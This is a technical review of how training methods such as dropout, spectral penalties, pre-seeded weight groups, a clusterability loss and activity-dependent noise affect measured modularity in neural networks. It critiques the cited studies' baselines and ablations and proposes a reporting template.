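A small calculation shows why copies are useful. Suppose a later unit needs a signal s from the layer. Dropout silences each unit with probability p and usually multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. If one unit carries the signal, the variance of what arrives is

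s² × p/(1 − p).

At a dropout rate of 50%, a single hidden unit that sends an average signal of s to a later unit delivers either 0 or 2s, so the variance is s². If n copies of the unit carry the signal, each with 1/n of the original weight, the variance is n times smaller. With 16 copies it is s²/16, so the later unit receives a much steadier signal.

Lange and colleagues believed they were the first to describe this effect, although Morcos and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that networks could guard against dropout by copying information to other units. Lange and colleagues also suggested that copying may explain why dropout lowers the n-cut in the networks of Filan and colleagues. This is plausible, but neither group tested it.

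#### A high score without a division of labour

Suppose a layer of 64 units carries four unrelated signals, each copied by 16 units. All the similarity lies within the four groups, so Q is 0.75, the maximum for four groups. But if the score for every digit depends on all four signals, no group specialises in particular digits, and removing any one group impairs recognition of all ten digits.

Copying can also raise Q without changing the network's function. If the 16 units in each group were only loosely similar before dropout, and every unit was somewhat similar to units outside its group, Q would be lower than 0.75 even if the layer carried the same four signals. Lange and colleagues accept that the increase "has little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module.

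An ablation test could distinguish copies from units with complementary roles. Researchers could remove a random half of each group and double the activations of the other half. Accuracy should hardly change if the units are copies, but it should fall if each unit contributes something different.

### Training networks to be modular

Dropout, penalties and pruning change modularity as a side effect. Other procedures optimize it directly. The choice of baseline matters even more for these, because a network can improve the score it is trained on without developing separate functions.

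#### Penalising eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering. A low k-th eigenvalue means the graph divides easily into k parts. In the earlier graph of four units with two weights of 3 and two of 1, the second eigenvalue is 0.5. Halving the two weak weights lowers it to 0.29. Because an eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary training can reduce it along with the loss.

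Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can lower the eigenvalues, and therefore the penalty, without changing what the network computes. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias always had the same overall size.

The comparison used ten networks trained with the penalty and ten trained without it, all on digit images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 units.

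| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues write that the penalised networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy, but before pruning this is true only in absolute terms. The penalty lowered the networks' n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of their shuffled copies fell further, to 8.14. The average network's n-cut therefore went from slightly below that of its copies to more than three standard deviations above it.

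A likely reason is that the penalty made the weights more uneven. The researchers note that more weights near zero make a network easier to cut, and a shuffled copy has just as many of these weights as the original. The penalty also targeted divisions into two, three or four groups, while the reported n-cuts use 12 groups. Computing the n-cuts with four groups would have tested the penalty more directly.

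The relative claim holds after pruning. The penalised networks were 12.7% below their copies, compared with 4.3% for the others. But accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the error rate rose by more than half, which is substantial for an easy task.

#### Starting with groups

A simpler method is to put groups into the weights before training. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, and multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1. Between hidden layers, about 46% of the total weight now connects units with the same tag, compared with 10% without the scaling. Training then proceeds as usual.

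In pruned fully connected digit classifiers, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while the shuffled copies stayed at 9.20. The effect was much larger than that of dropout. Test accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 98.3% compared with 98.4%.

The method had little effect in convolutional networks. All ten small networks passed the shuffle test before pruning but none passed afterwards, and no VGG network passed before or after. However, the researchers used a weaker setting for these networks, with multipliers of 0.8 and 2.8, so the comparison between architectures is uneven.

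The low n-cuts in the fully connected networks are also hard to interpret. Shuffling destroys the groups that the researchers built into the starting weights, so a trained network can have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies simply because it kept some of those weights. A better baseline is the same network before training, which would show whether training strengthened or weakened the groups. Neither comparison would show whether the groups perform different functions.

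#### A clusterability loss

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, also choose the groups in advance, but they add a term to the loss that favours those groups throughout training. They divide the units on both sides of a weight matrix into k equal blocks, pair the blocks, and calculate

C = Σ wᵢⱼ² (same group) / Σ wᵢⱼ² (all weights).

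Training then minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the importance of modularity. For the graph with weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1, C is 18/20 = 0.9. Using absolute weights instead of squared weights would give 6/8 = 0.75, so C makes the network look more separated.

If the weights are unrelated to the groups, C is about 1/k for k groups. Spectral clustering of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two groups gave a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, two passes of fine-tuning with the new loss raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 for four groups.

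A high C shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the groups have separate functions. To test whether they do, the researchers switched off one group at a time, and then all the groups except one. In a clustered CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The researchers concluded that groups specialise in certain classes.

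For each sample, the researchers counted how many of the four groups in GPT-2 small failed to produce the correct prediction alone. All four failed on about 30% of samples in an ordinary fine-tuned model, but on only about 1% in the modular one. The researchers describe the 30% as relying on all four groups, but the count only shows that no single group was sufficient, so two together might have been enough. The modular model's result looks more like redundancy than specialisation, because on many samples three of the four groups could each produce the right answer alone.

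The latest version of the paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, withdraws the claim about specialisation. According to its abstract, the modular networks have smaller circuits but are no more specialised by task than ordinary ones.

The modular network does have smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, repeatedly removing connections that didn't contribute to recognising it left circuits with 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The smaller circuits help anyone who has to trace them, but they follow almost directly from the training. With four groups, three quarters of the connections in a clustered layer run between groups, and the loss has already pushed those weights towards zero.

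#### Noise that grows with activity

In December 2025, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, reported that random noise can produce separate groups without anyone choosing them. The idea comes from biology, where a neuron's firing rate varies more when the rate is higher. The researchers added noise to each hidden activation h during training, with a variance of

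σ² × |h|^α.

The noise is additive at α = 0, with the same size for every activation. It resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons at α = 1 and is multiplicative at α = 2, with a standard deviation proportional to the activation.

The main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units, which pass on a tenth of any negative value instead of zero. Groups were counted by comparing the units' incoming weights and looking for eigenvalues near zero, one for each separate group. Networks trained with Poisson or multiplicative noise formed four clear groups, while those trained with additive noise or no noise mixed the four inputs.

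For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, noise raises the expected loss by

σ² × Σ wⱼᵢ² |hᵢ|^α,

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to output j. If α is 0, the activations drop out and only the squared weights are left, so additive noise has the same effect as an L2 penalty on those weights.

Two signals show why the other kinds of noise discourage mixing. Let s₁ and s₂ vary independently and evenly between 0 and 2. A network can give each signal its own unit, or it can use h₁ = (s₁ − s₂ + 2)/√2 and h₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where the 2 keeps h₁ from going negative. The next layer can recover both signals exactly in either case. The average costs are:

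| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Multiplicative | 2.67σ² | 4.67σ² |

Mixed and unmixed arrangements have the same penalty under additive noise, but the mixed one has a 75% higher penalty under multiplicative noise because its units need higher activations. A linear unit can have a negative activation, so it does not need the added 2, and without it the two arrangements have the same penalty under multiplicative noise too. This agrees with the researchers' control experiment, in which a linear network stayed mixed despite multiplicative noise.

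Qian and colleagues also turned the extra cost into a penalty that has a similar effect without noise. It has several limits:

- Stronger noise produced clearer groups but a higher test loss in small networks.
- Groups emerged only with enough training examples, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task.
- ReLU units worked better than tanh or sigmoid units, whose activations have a ceiling.

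The networks that generalised well to new combinations of inputs were already modular before the training began. This shows an advantage of starting with separate channels, but it doesn't show that adding noise to an ordinary network helps.

The formula also applies to dropout, because silencing units at random creates noise with variance h² × p/(1 − p), which is the case α = 2 with σ² = p/(1 − p). Separating the signals and copying them both lower the penalty, since n copies with 1/n of the weight each reduce it n-fold. It isn't possible to tell from a score alone which has happened. It is easier to tell in the task with four functions, because a group with no connection to the other inputs can compute only one of the functions.

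Qian and colleagues suspect that an L2 penalty won't produce modular connections in any network. The small convolutional networks of Filan and colleagues seem to contradict this, since L2 gave them n-cuts far below those of their copies before pruning. But Filan and colleagues warn that L2 sometimes makes networks "spuriously clusterable", and a few channels with almost no connection to the rest could produce such low n-cuts. The group sizes would help settle whether that happened here.

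### A reporting template

A comparison should give four results for each training procedure. The last column shows the template filled in for the pruned digit classifiers with seven groups.

| Result | What to report | Dropout compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Mean and spread over at least five networks, with the number and sizes of the groups | n-cut of 4.22 ± 0.04, compared with 4.56 ± 0.05 |
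| Relative score | Distance from each network's own shuffled copies, as a percentage and in standard deviations, and the number of networks that pass | 10.4% below, compared with 3.3%; all 20 networks pass |
| Ablation result | Damage to each task or class, compared with random sets of the same size, and the effect of removing half a group | Not measured for these groups |
| Accuracy cost | Change in test accuracy at equal training time | 0.5 percentage points |

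The ablation result is most often missing, partly because it takes more work. The tests that Hod and colleagues developed need no human judgement, so researchers could run them on every network in a comparison. They can show whether a training procedure produces more groups that matter, but not what each group does. If this row is empty for a paper, its results support a claim about connections or similarity, and researchers shouldn't call the groups modules until someone has run the test.
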